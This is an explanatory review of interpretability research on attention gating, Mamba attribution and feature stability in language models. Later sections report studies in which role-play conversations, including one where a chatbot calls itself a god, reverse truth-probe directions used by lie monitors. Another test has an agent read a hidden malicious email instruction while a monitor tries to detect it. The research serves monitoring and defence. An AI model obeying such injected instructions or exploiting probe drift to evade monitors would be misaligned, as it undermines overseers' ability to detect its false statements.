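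Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model in the study completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to their initials, but "National" has almost no influence on the output. The researchers suspect that "National" acts mainly by changing the attention patterns, which the graph leaves out because attention is held fixed. They say their graphs account for the information that moves between positions but "not why the model moved that information".

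Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) write in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that the missing information makes attribution graphs useless for many prompts, because the crux of the computation is which attention heads carried an edge and why those heads attended where they did. (A head is one of several attention mechanisms that work side by side in a layer.) This is the judgement of the people who built the method, and they support it with examples, but they don't say what proportion of prompts is affected.

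### Splitting the attention score

To set its weights, a head first calculates a score for each pair of positions. If x_q is the vector of activity at the position that gathers information (the query) and x_k the vector at a position it might draw from (the key), the score is

score(q, k) = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k,

where W_QK is a matrix of learned weights. A function called softmax then takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum over all positions, so that the weights add up to one.

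The score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in either vector while the other stays constant. If features with activations a_i and directions u_i make up x_q, and features with activations b_j and directions v_j make up x_k, then

score(q, k) = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (u_iᵀ W_QK v_j).

Kamath and colleagues call this decomposition QK attribution. The full version also has terms for biases and for the part of the activity that the features don't capture. Each term belongs to a pair of features, one on each side, and the pair is credited with the whole product, so the product doesn't have to be divided between its factors. The Shapley-Taylor index with a zero reference assigns credit the same way, and here the split is exact without sampling. With a hundred active features on each side, a single head has 10,000 terms for every pair of positions, so the researchers sort them by size and inspect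 the largest.

They also had to find out which heads to inspect. An edge in the original graphs could pass through any chain of heads in the layers between two features. With ten heads per layer and the option of skipping a layer, five layers already allow 11⁵, or 161,051, routes. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training sparse autoencoders, which find features in the activity passing from each layer to the next, so that every edge spans a single layer. The part of an edge that passes through attention is then

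Σ_h a_s a_t (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) · attention_h,

with one term for each head h. The bracket is the signal, which measures how strongly the head turns feature s into feature t, and the last factor is the gate. The price of this design is that effects through the MLPs are no longer linear, so the graph may apply only very close to the prompt at hand.

### Aunt Sally

Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The frozen graph has a strong edge from the "Sally" features on the earlier word directly to the output "Sally". This is correct but unhelpful, since it means only that the model wrote "Sally" because it attended to the earlier "Sally".

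QK attribution showed why the heads that carried the edge attended to "Sally". They attended both to names in general and specifically to the names of aunts and uncles. The specific effect depends on a feature that marks "Sally" as an aunt's name. An earlier group of heads supplied the information for that feature by copying "Aunt" onto the next word. The attention scores of these earlier heads came mostly from "first name" features on the query side paired with "title before a name" features on the key side. The first "Aunt" therefore influenced the output partly by changing a gate, because it marked "Sally" in a way that made a later head attend to it. A graph with frozen attention omits the effect of that mark on attention.

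To test this, the researchers chose the heads that contributed most to the edge, between 3 and 10 per cent of all heads. In those heads they scaled the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only in the calculation of the attention scores, so the information the heads could carry from "Sally" stayed the same. With the features removed, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. Because the researchers changed the gate but not the signal, this is much better evidence of gating than deleting the word would have been.

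The researchers think they had to steer so many heads because other heads compensate. If one head stops attending to "Sally", a later one may start. When they froze the attention patterns of all the heads they weren't steering, they got the same effect by steering fewer than half as many. Freezing attention had hidden the mechanism in the graph, but it was useful here as an experimental control.

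An attention score can also have several independent causes. When the aunt is "Mary Sue" and the prompt ends with "Aunt Mary", query-side "Mary" features pair with key-side features for the word after "Mary", and aunt-name features on the two sides pair with each other. The cross terms between these two pairings are weak. Saying that the head attends to aunts' names would therefore describe only part of what it responds to, and Kamath and colleagues call even their two-part account a dramatic oversimplification.

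### One source, two effects

In another example, the prompt asked in what year World War II ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answered "B", and the frozen graph again had a direct edge from the "B" in the question to the "B" in the answer. The QK terms showed that the relevant heads favoured positions with "correct answer" features. Part of this preference came from a constant query-side term and was always present. The rest depended on context suggesting that a multiple-choice answer was due, so the same "correct answer" feature attracts more attention in some contexts than in others.

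The researchers weakened the "correct answer" features on the words of option B, either alone or while adding them to option A or C, and presented the resulting changes in the model's answer as validation. They couldn't fully explain how the model identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other words.

Yes-or-no questions about bananas are the closest example to the kind of modulation that fixed descriptions leave out. Haiku outputs "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Tracing back from each answer, the researchers found a "plausible properties" feature in the first case and a "discordant statements" feature in the second. Both received strong input from features on "banana". The "banana" features differed slightly between the prompts, but the differences did not explain the opposite answers.

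The heads explained them. One set carried the edge from "banana" in the yellow case, and another carried it in the red case. The pair "banana" and "yellow" raised the scores of the first set and lowered those of the second, and "banana" and "red" did the reverse. The two sets of heads can together reverse an effect that neither could reverse alone, like the two LSTM cells whose outputs combined to (2g − 1)·x.

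On the yellow prompt, the researchers suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one, only in the query-side input to these heads. The first set of heads attended less to "banana" and the second set more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Changing the answer from "No" to "Yes" required stronger steering. The same heads also distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23".

Steering also settled an older guess about how Haiku completes the French for "the opposite of 'small' is" with "grand". The original graph had edges from "small" to "large" but did not show what caused the reversal. The new terms included "opposite" features on the query side. When the researchers inhibited these features, the model's output shifted toward synonyms of "small", such as "peu" and "faible".

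All of these cases come from one model and from prompts the researchers selected, so they show that frozen graphs can miss the decisive step but not how often this happens. The evidence for the individual prompts is still strong, because in most of them changing only the gate changed the answer in the predicted direction.

### Competition between positions

QK attribution explains a score, but the gate is the softmax weight, which depends on the scores at every position. If one position scores 2 and its only competitor scores 0, the first gets a weight of 0.88. If the competitor's score rises to 2, the first position's weight drops to 0.5, although its QK terms are unchanged. Conversely, a pair of features that adds 5 to the score at every position would be at the top of the sorted list everywhere without changing any weight.

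Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Their method calculates the terms at all positions, including negative ones, but they have no automatic way to find the important inhibitory effects and must look for them by hand. They also set aside the effect of word order. If a text mentions several aunts, the model should presumably prefer the most recent one, and in many models part of the score depends on position in a way that the features don't capture.

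Taking the derivative of the softmax would not solve the problem. The slope of a weight with respect to its own score is the weight times one minus the weight, so at a weight of 0.99 it is only about 0.01. This is the saturated gate again. Comparing two positions avoids the problem, because the logarithm of the ratio between their weights is exactly the difference between their scores:

log(attention_k / attention_j) = score(q, k) − score(q, j).

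The difference between two scores can be split into contributions from pairs of features, just as a single score can, and anything that raises both scores equally cancels out. But a researcher still has to choose which competitor to use for the comparison, and a long text contains thousands.

### The selective scan as a sum

State space models such as Mamba have no softmax, but their selection parameters play a similar role. The selective recurrence is

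h_t = Ā_t h_{t−1} + B̄_t x_t, y_t = C_t h_t,

where Ā_t, B̄_t and C_t all depend on the current input. Once we fix their values, we can write the output at the last step T as a sum over inputs:

y_T = Σ_s C_T (Ā_T ⋯ Ā_{s+1}) B̄_s x_s.

Each term is one input's contribution to the state, scaled by every later step and read out at the end. Du and colleagues' formula for GRUs has the same structure.

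An input's attribution can be zero even when the attributions sum exactly and the input had a large effect. In the simple gated recurrence from *Mamba*, h_t = (1 − g_t)h_{t−1} + g_t x_t, suppose the state holds 2 from an earlier word. The next word carries a value of 0 but sets the gate to 0.9, so the state becomes 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.2. With the gate held fixed, the decomposition assigns 0.2 to the earlier word and 0 to the later one, even though the later word erased 90 per cent of the stored value.

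Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, apply the decomposition to VideoMamba, a model that classifies video clips. They contrast it with an older approach, hidden attention, which treats the coefficient in front of each x_s as an attention weight and writes out the weights between all pairs of positions. Sixteen frames of video produce 3,137 positions, and they calculate that the full set of weights would take up 56 gigabytes for one block of the network and 1.3 terabytes for the whole network. READ calculates only the row of weights for the position that the classifier reads, which takes a single forward pass.

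The decomposition is exact only within a block. To get from a block's state to the final class score, READ uses a first-order estimate that ignores how later blocks transform the contribution. It still does fairly well in tests that restore or remove the most relevant parts of a clip. For ranking whole frames, it beat MambaLRP, a competing method, on two of three datasets (0.144 to 0.139 on Kinetics-400 and 0.298 to 0.253 on COIN). MambaLRP did better on the third, and on all three for ranking regions within frames. COIN also includes labels for when each step of a procedure takes place, and READ's most relevant frame fell within the labelled step in 53 to 59 per cent of clips, compared with 44 to 52 per cent for random scores.

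### The other gate in a Mamba block

A Mamba block has a second gate, which multiplies the result of the scan by a function of z, a set of numbers that the block separately calculates from its input. READ freezes this gate too. Trędowicz and colleagues tested what each part of the block contributes by processing clip B with some parts set to values recorded from clip A. The table shows how often the model then predicted A's class, for 40 pairs of clips per dataset. Δ is the step size, which helps to set Ā and B̄.

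| Values taken from clip A | Something-Something v2 | Kinetics-400 |
|---|---|---|
| z, Δ, B and C | 92% | 92% |
| z only | 88% | 92% |
| Δ, B and C | 2% | 0% |
| None | 2% | 2% |

Taking the z values from clip A nearly always made the model predict A's class, but taking the selection parameters (Δ, B and C) from clip A almost never did. Selection still mattered, because with A's selection parameters the outputs no longer resembled those for clip B. The correlation between the two sets of outputs was only 0.26 on one dataset and 0.32 on the other.

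Trędowicz and colleagues take the result as support for READ, because READ scales every contribution by the recorded value of z and so doesn't discard the part that carries the class. But this defence doesn't cover what causes z to take that value. If a frame affects the prediction by changing z in a later block, READ gives it no credit for that effect, and the table suggests that the omission could be large. It is hard to tell how large from the exchange alone, because by the later blocks z comes from a network that has already processed clip A, so it may carry A's class as content rather than control which frames count.

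### Crediting one gate and freezing the others

MambaLRP treats the two kinds of gate differently. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, adapted layer-wise relevance propagation to Mamba by holding the selection parameters constant, which the brackets indicate:

h_t = [Ā_t] h_{t−1} + [B̄_t] x_t, y_t = [C_t] h_t.

At the gate after the scan, they use the half-and-half rule instead. An input can therefore receive relevance for its effect through z but not for its effect through selection, so the word that erased the memory in the example above would still receive no relevance.

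Their reason for freezing selection is that relevance should keep the same total from layer to layer. With ordinary gradients it doesn't, and they work out the surplus. If θ_t stands for the selection parameters, the part of it that comes from the current input is

(∂f/∂θ_t)(∂θ_t/∂x_t) x_t.

Freezing attention and selection restores the total by deleting the modulation term, which describes how the input affects the output f by changing the selection parameters.

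In their tests, freezing selection nonetheless improved the explanations. The score in the table measures how much more the output falls when they remove the most relevant inputs first rather than last. SST-2 consists of film reviews and ImageNet of photographs.

| Version of MambaLRP | SST-2 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 1.98 | 4.72 |
| Gate after the scan frozen as well | 1.58 | 3.59 |
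| Selection not frozen | 0.58 | 0.14 |

Crediting the gate after the scan helped, whereas Arras and colleagues found that the half-and-half rule did no better than random deletion in LSTMs. The results may differ because a Mamba block applies this gate once, outside the recurrence, so the halving doesn't build up over time steps as it does in an LSTM.

In the last row, the method that credits selection is ordinary gradient times input, which counts a product twice. Its poor result may therefore show only that this is a poor way to credit selection, not that selection deserves no credit. A fairer comparison needs a rule that credits selection and whose attributions still sum to the model's output.

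### Giving selection its own share

Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, a preprint that has not yet been through peer review, provide such a rule for the image classifier VMamba. They explain the difference between the class score for an image and the score for a reference image. Where two factors multiply, they split the interaction equally, which for a single product gives the Shapley values. What an input adds to VMamba's state is a product of three factors (the step size, B and the content), so they extend the rule. For a product abc, the first factor gets

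R_a = b⁰c⁰Δa + ½c⁰ΔaΔb + ½b⁰ΔaΔc + ⅓ΔaΔbΔc,

where b⁰ and c⁰ are reference values and Δ is the change from the reference. Each interaction is thus divided equally among the factors that take part in it. The shares of the step size, B and C together make up the relevance of selection.

The rule gives a score to the word that erases the state. Suppose that in the reference the state is 0 and the retained share is 1, meaning the network keeps everything it holds. In the actual case the state is 2 and the retained share is 0.1. The content then gets a score of (2 − 0)(0.1 + 1)/2 = 1.1, and the retained share gets (0.1 − 1)(2 + 0)/2 = −0.9. The two scores add up to the output of 0.2, and the −0.9 passes back through the gate to the erasing word.

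Kakati and Puhan compared methods on 1,000 photographs by replacing pixels in order of relevance, with a score much like the one in the MambaLRP tests. When they replaced pixels with the average colour, MambaLIFT did best on both sizes of VMamba:

| Method | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| MambaLIFT | 4.16 | 3.81 |
| MambaLRP | 3.88 | 3.72 |
| Integrated gradients, noise references | 2.54 | 2.68 |
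| Gradient times input | 0.12 | −0.06 |

MambaLIFT's advantage over MambaLRP almost disappeared when the researchers replaced pixels with a blurred copy of the image. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.003 to 0.118 on the smaller model and from −0.029 to 0.087 on the larger one. By the criteria they had set in advance, MambaLIFT was no worse than MambaLRP on the smaller model and equivalent to it on the larger one.

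It is also doubtful that crediting selection produced the advantage. MambaLIFT's main results use four images of random noise as references. On the photographs set aside for tuning, this version scored up to 4.10, while MambaLRP scored at most 3.85. With an average-colour reference, MambaLIFT reached only 3.83, and with a blurred reference 3.74. MambaLIFT credited selection under all three references, so the choice of reference seems to have mattered more. The comparison also doesn't test the half-and-half rule for the gate after the scan, because the VMamba versions tested don't have that gate.

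In every block of the smaller model, the method assigned the largest share of the relevance, between 38 and 84 per cent, to the path that bypasses the block's computation. Within the scan, content had positive relevance in all 14 blocks, and selection had negative relevance in nine. Memory's share of the scan's relevance rose from 21 per cent in the first block to between 59 and 76 per cent in the network's third stage. Changing the reference barely changed the ranking of blocks for content and memory (correlations of 0.88 to 0.99), but it changed the ranking for selection more (0.61 to 0.80).

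### Shares that add up without predicting

Kakati and Puhan tested whether relevance predicts how the class score changes when part of a block is reset to its reference value. Negative relevance for selection, for example, might suggest that the score would rise after selection is reset. They reset one part of one block at a time and measured how far the score fell. With the noise references, the correlation between relevance and the measured effect was 0.29 for content, 0.24 for the whole scan, −0.09 for selection and −0.11 for memory.

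Memory showed the most striking mismatch between relevance and the effect of removal. On 250 images, its relevance amounted to 30 per cent of the difference in class score between image and reference, but the score rose by 29 per cent of that difference when the researchers stopped every scan from carrying forward the difference between the two inputs. The relevance might have suggested a fall of about 30 per cent. With the average colour as the reference, memory's share was 10 per cent, and removing it raised the score by 25 per cent. The score fell only with the blurred reference, by 15 per cent compared with a share of 56 per cent.

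Relevance and effect can differ without any error in the arithmetic. In the erasing example, the retained share has a relevance of −0.9, but resetting it to 1 raises the output from 0.2 to 2, which is an effect of −1.8. The content has a relevance of 1.1, but resetting it lowers the output only from 0.2 to 0, which is an effect of 0.2. The relevances therefore add up to 0.2, while the effects add up to −1.6. A single product is enough to make relevance and effect differ, and VMamba contains many. For very small changes, where interactions hardly matter, Kakati and Puhan found that the two agreed to within 0.14 per cent.

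The resets are also an imperfect standard, because they combine the content of a photograph with selection parameters from an image of noise, a combination the network would never encounter in normal use. Still, a researcher who reads a share of 30 per cent as "the prediction would lose 30 per cent without this" would have been wrong about the direction of the change in two of the three cases. Kakati and Puhan say that the decomposition accounts for the output and does not estimate the effects of interventions.

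### Gates in looped transformers

Some newer designs let the network's state help set the gate, as in an LSTM. *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (Hegazy, Alanwar and Elhoushi, 2026) describes a language model that saves memory by running the same few layers several times. An opening set of layers processes the text once, and its output, h^(pre), stays available throughout. A shared set of layers then runs R times, and a closing set produces the prediction. One version stores the weights of nine layers but executes 24.

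On each pass r, a gate decides how much of the old state to keep:

h^(r) = g^(r) ⊙ h^(r−1) + (1 − g^(r)) ⊙ o^(r),

where o^(r) is what the shared layers propose. A small network calculates g^(r) from the previous state h^(r−1) and the stored output h^(pre). This is the update of a gated recurrent network, except that it runs over the depth of the model instead of the length of the text.

If we freeze the gates, the final state is again a sum, with one term for the starting state and one for each pass:

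h^(R) = (g^(R) ⊙ ⋯ ⊙ g^(1)) ⊙ h^(0) + Σ_r (g^(R) ⊙ ⋯ ⊙ g^(r+1)) ⊙ (1 − g^(r)) ⊙ o^(r).

The terms show how much each pass contributed but not why the model kept or overwrote that pass's results. Because each term covers a whole pass, tracing a contribution back to individual words also requires holding the attention inside the shared layers fixed.

The gate's network has the same weights on every pass and the stored output doesn't change, so apart from the random noise the designers add, only the state can change the gate between passes. The gate can let the output of a unit in the shared layers into the state on one pass and keep almost all of it out on the next, so a description of the unit's effect would have to specify the pass.

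Gradients may also understate the role of these gates, as with the fully open gate described earlier. Hegazy and colleagues start training with a bias of +4, so the gate starts at about 0.98, and the model then learns which parts of the state to overwrite. To find out whether the stored text or the current state is keeping a gate open on a given pass, a researcher would have to change one while holding the other fixed.

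## Do features keep their meaning as a conversation goes on?

Each node in an attribution graph has a readable label, such as "name of aunt or uncle" for a feature active on the word "Sally". Researchers usually write the label after reading the passages that activate the feature most strongly. They then apply it wherever the feature appears, even thousands of words into a conversation, which assumes that the feature means the same thing at every position. Researchers make the same assumption when they use probes, which are simple classifiers fitted to a model's activity to detect a property such as whether a statement is true.

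### One neuron, three labels

Early evidence that a neuron's apparent meaning can depend on the text used to study it came from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) took neurons from the model's final layer and read the ten sentences that activated each one most strongly in each of four collections of text. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described an event. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have found a convincing label for the neuron that did not fit the others.

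Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or chosen at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the top-activating sets for neurons and 14 per cent of the randomly chosen sets. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons, produced patterns about as often as neurons did (82 per cent), so a clear pattern is weak evidence that a neuron represents anything in particular.

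Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's activation space. The four collections occupy different regions of that space, and similar sentences lie close together within each region. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours with a shared topic, even if the direction is unrelated to that topic. The neuron computes the same function throughout, so its label was too narrow, and the illusion isn't evidence that context modulated the neuron.

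Some directions kept a meaning. The researchers counted how often each of 915 common tokens (words or pieces of words) appeared as a neuron's activation rose. Within one collection, the count rose or fell steadily for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron–token pairs, compared with 1.7 per cent expected by chance. It did so in all four collections for 1.9 per cent of pairs. That is far more than chance would produce in all four, but most of the patterns found in one collection did not hold in all the others.

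### A direction that changes sides

The same problem can arise within a conversation, without any change of dataset. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They wrote yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and balanced them so that "yes" and "no" were equally often correct. They gave the model each question twice, once with each answer filled in, and recorded its activity on the answer token. They then used logistic regression to find the direction in this activity that best separated factual from non-factual answers.

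If φ(q, a) is the score of answer a to question q along this direction, a⁺ the factual answer and a⁻ the non-factual one, the margin over a set of questions is

margin = Σ_i [φ(q_i, a_i⁺) − φ(q_i, a_i⁻)].

A positive margin means that factual answers score higher overall, and a negative one means that non-factual answers do. Suppose a factual answer scores 2 and a non-factual one −2, for a margin of 4. If a conversation lowers both scores by 3, the margin is still 4, although a monitor that flags every score below zero would now flag both answers. If the scores swap, the margin is −4. The change in margin between two contexts is thus a four-point difference, calculated from the scores of both kinds of answer in both contexts, so it reflects modulation but not shifts that affect both scores equally.

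In a preliminary experiment, the researchers placed a short exchange before each question. In it, the user announces that it is opposite day, and the model's prewritten replies accept this and answer two questions wrongly. The margin shrank after the announcement and turned negative after the two wrong answers. A direction fitted to ethics questions also flipped, and both results appeared in another model, Qwen3 14B.

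The researchers suspected that their direction tracked the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. So they refitted it on questions from both ordinary and opposite-day contexts, where it had to separate true from false answers in both. They used this more robust direction in the conversations that followed.

In one conversation, which came from earlier research, a chatbot discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, which a language model wrote for the study, a chatbot explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Gemma had produced neither, so the researchers replayed the scripts as if it had. The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions about the topic of the conversation became negative. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

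| Questions | No earlier text | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% correct | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The researchers counted "no" as the factual answer to questions such as "Do you experience qualia?", which some philosophers would dispute. The chakras conversation is the better test because its answers are less ambiguous.

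They also chose which layer to analyse partly by how well it handled generic questions in these same conversations, which favours stability on those questions. However, the results came in the same order in all the later layers, from about the point where factuality first became readable.

Several variations help to narrow down the cause:

- When the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, they saw a similar flip.
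- In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the model took each side.
- Stories had much less effect. After a story about a civilization inside the sun, the margin barely moved, and a story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name moved it somewhat more.
- After the chakras conversation, one further exchange in which the model criticizes its earlier replies brought the margin part of the way back.
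- The 12B version of Gemma showed somewhat weaker flips, and the 4B version changed little. The smaller model may simply be worse at using a long context.

One conversation also changed the effect of steering, which pushes a model's activity along a chosen direction. For this test, the researchers fitted a direction just before the answer, and pushing along it normally made the model say "yes" more often. After the chakras conversation, the same push made the model say "no" more often, but after the consciousness conversation it worked as usual.

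### Did the representation change, or was the label wrong?

These results could mean either that Gemma's representation of what is true changed during the conversation, or that the fitted direction never measured truth and only happened to match it at first.

The refit rules out the simplest version of the second reading, in which the direction tracks whatever answer the model is about to give. But a fit can separate only properties that differ in the training data, and the researchers did not vary whether the character the model is playing would sincerely believe the answer. The table includes this property and compares a false answer across three contexts.

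| Context | True? | Does the model usually give it? | Would the character believe it? | Side of the refitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier text | No | No | No | Non-factual |
| Opposite day | No | Yes | No | Non-factual |
| Chakras conversation | No | Yes | Yes | Factual |

Somebody playing opposite day still knows the real answer, so truth and the character's beliefs agree in both training contexts. They differ only in the conversation, where the direction follows the character's beliefs. Lampinen and colleagues favour a similar interpretation, in which the representations change to fit the role the model is playing but its underlying knowledge need not change. This interpretation fits the argument between two copies, the weak effect of stories and the partial recovery after self-criticism.

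On this interpretation, whether the direction's selectivity is fixed depends on the label. Its relation to "what the current character believes" stays the same, but its relation to "what is true" reverses. That reversal is a problem for anyone using the direction to detect false statements, whichever label they choose.

Other research shows that a direction can easily be mistaken for one that tracks truth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B to statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 the probes were almost perfect on these statements, but between layers 4 and 10 they got negated statements almost perfectly backwards, scoring the true statement "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. A probe that detected only whether the city and the country belong together would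 make the same mistake. By the middle layers the probes handled negation well, so this mistake probably doesn't explain Gemma's flips, which persisted through the later layers.

Other evidence suggests that role-play does not always move a truth probe far. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They tested false claims that the figure would have accepted, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones 1, fine-tuning the model to play the figure raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05. They report that prompting and in-context examples also made little difference, although all three methods kept these claims closer to the true side than other false claims. In contrast, training that made the model broadly misaligned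 raised the scores of false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28.

It isn't clear why Gemma's flips were so much larger. Sturgeon and colleagues measured activity at the end of a statement in the user's turn, but they got similar results when the statement was in the model's turn, so the choice of turn probably doesn't explain the difference. A likelier explanation is that their prompts and examples described who the character was, whereas the chakras script had the model repeatedly make claims about the topic of the questions. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, and the two studies also used different models.

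Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations and concepts. Because they read the activity after the answer was in the text, they can't tell whether the factuality direction causes the model's answers. Asking the question may also have changed the role the model was playing. They don't know the mechanism behind the flips.

### What sparse autoencoders assume about time

A sparse autoencoder finds features without labels such as "true" and "false", so it might seem to avoid the problem. It describes the model's activity x_t at position t as a combination Dz_t, where the columns of D are the feature directions and z_t says how active each feature is. Training makes the following sum small:

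Σ_t [‖x_t − Dz_t‖² + λR(z_t)].

The first term is the reconstruction error, and R is a penalty on active features. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show what this implies about time. Minimizing the sum is equivalent to finding the most probable features under an assumption about which features are likely beforehand:

P(z_1, …, z_T) ∝ Π_t exp(−λR(z_t)).

Adding the penalties over positions amounts to multiplying probabilities, which is valid only if the positions are independent. Under this assumption, fifty words about plants don't make a "plants" feature any more likely to be active on the next word. The number of active features must also have the same distribution at the start of a text as at the end.

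Lubana and colleagues found that real model activity varied in more dimensions later in a text, and that the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80 per cent of its variance at a given position. They prove that if activity varies locally in at least as many dimensions as the number of features the autoencoder may use at once, an accurate autoencoder must switch between sets of features even for nearly identical activity. A feature may then stop activating because the autoencoder now represents its concept with another feature, even though nothing relevant has changed in the model.

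The independence assumption is a preference that influences training, but the trained features can still be strongly correlated over time because the activity they describe already contains the context. The assumption that a feature's meaning stays constant is separate. It comes from using the same directions and labels at every position, so even an autoencoder that modeled time perfectly could have a feature whose label stops being accurate halfway through a conversation.

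### A predictable part and a new part

Lubana and colleagues propose a method called Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits the activity at each position in two:

x_t = Dz_{p,t} + Dz_{n,t}.

An attention layer calculates the predictable part, z_p, as a weighted mixture of what came before. An ordinary sparse autoencoder then describes the rest, the novel part z_n. Only the novel part has to be sparse and is assumed to be independent over time.

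The method reconstructed the language model Gemma 2 2B's activity on web text as accurately as the best standard autoencoder, with both explaining 79 per cent of the variance. On a similarity measure from 0 to 1, the predictable part scored 0.75 against the slowly changing half of the activity and 0.18 against the fast half, while the novel part scored 0.19 against the slow half and 0.75 against the fast half. Standard autoencoders scored about 0.36 and 0.54, so they captured more of the fast changes than the slow ones.

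In 50 synthetic stories, the predictable part was similar for tokens from the same event and much less similar across events, while standard features mostly grouped tokens by wording. In chats, the predictable part separated the user's words from the assistant's, even though the researchers had trained the method on a version of Gemma that had no chat training.

In the most relevant test, researchers used context to give ordinary words a new meaning. They arranged words such as "apple" and "car" in a graph and listed the words visited on a 500-step random walk. The model could learn only from that list which words were neighbours. Its activity came to mirror the graph, and the predictable part showed the layout clearly, while standard features and the novel part showed it only partially. When the researchers replaced the model's last state with the predictable code for another word, its next-word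 predictions changed as the graph implied for four of the nine words. No other code made this possible. A standard feature labelled "apple" could be correct throughout this text without capturing the meaning "apple" had gained there.

Their evidence from misleading sentences is weaker. In "The old man the boat", "man" is a verb, but readers tend to realize this only later. The predictable part related the subject, verb and object in much the same way in this sentence as in the clear sentence "The sailors man the boat", whereas standard features related them very differently in the two sentences. Lubana and colleagues suggest that the predictable part captures the correct grammar, but a code that changes slowly may just respond less when one word is swapped.

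The split also doesn't isolate modulation. Its two parts are added, and the current token influences both because it helps set the attention weights for the predictable part. An effect that depends jointly on the word and its context could appear in either part. The researchers acknowledge that the novel part may not be independent over time and that they have tested few causal effects. Training worked best on the middle layers, while in a late layer of Llama the novel part dominated.

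### Features with a longer memory

Other researchers have kept the ordinary autoencoder but trained some of its features to change slowly. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) reserve 20 per cent of the features for high-level content. During training, these features must be similar on neighbouring tokens and different on tokens from other texts. The second requirement prevents the features from becoming constant.

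On Gemma 2 2B, this training barely affected reconstruction, with 75 per cent of the variance explained compared with 75 and 76 per cent for two standard designs. The features were better indicators of a passage's subject and of which passage a token came from. This improvement is more informative than the features' steadiness, because the training directly rewards steadiness. In Pythia, a smaller model, replacing the contrast between texts with a plain penalty on change reduced accuracy by 7 percentage points for subject and 10 for passage.

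Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let each feature learn its own timescale. The activation a_j of feature j feeds into a state h_j, and the autoencoder reconstructs the model's activity from these states:

h_j^{(t)} = λ_j h_j^{(t−1)} + (1 − λ_j) a_j^{(t)}.

If λ_j is 0.5, less than 1 per cent of an activation's contribution remains after seven tokens, whereas if it is 0.99, half remains after 69. This update rule is the simplest gated recurrence from *Mamba* with the gate held constant, so a feature's contribution decays at the same rate regardless of the text. The method can therefore represent how long information lasts, but not a context that causes the network to discard it early.

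The table compares the methods on Gemma 2 2B, using figures from Luo and colleagues. The first column measures the largest jumps between neighbouring tokens, so lower values mean steadier features. The second shows how well a short written explanation of a feature predicts when that feature is active. BatchTopK and Matryoshka are standard designs.

| Features | Size of jumps | Explanation score |
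|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, all | 0.14 | 0.87 |
| Matryoshka, all | 0.15 | 0.89 |
| Temporal, high-level | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Temporal, low-level | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| Persistent, slowest 1 per cent | 0.03 | 0.79 |
| Persistent, fastest half | 0.18 | 0.89 |

Persistent autoencoders explained as much variance as BatchTopK (73 per cent) but used slightly more active features per token. The value of 0.03 is low partly because, under the formula, a state with λ_j = 0.99 can move only 1 per cent of the way toward the current activation at each token. The slow features were also the hardest to explain from individual passages.

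The gains in steadiness may not replicate across training runs. On Pythia, Bhalla and colleagues measured smaller jumps in their method's high-level features than in its low-level ones (0.09 against 0.17), but Luo and colleagues trained their own version and found the reverse (0.18 against 0.11).

The slow features carried useful information. A probe that used the features with the largest λ_j predicted the subject of a text almost as well as one whose features the researchers chose using the subject labels. In another test, an AI agent read a malicious instruction hidden in material such as an email, and a second model monitored the record of the agent's work. Slow features still gave a usable signal of the instruction up to 350 tokens later, when detection accuracy with fast and standard features had fallen toward chance.

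However, the autoencoder carries its states forward itself, so a signal in those states may no longer be in the monitoring model's own activity. This helps anyone building a monitor but makes it harder to tell what the model represents. Luo and colleagues think that both the stored state and fresh activations contribute, and they found that pushing the model along the slow directions changed its judgement about whether an attack had occurred.

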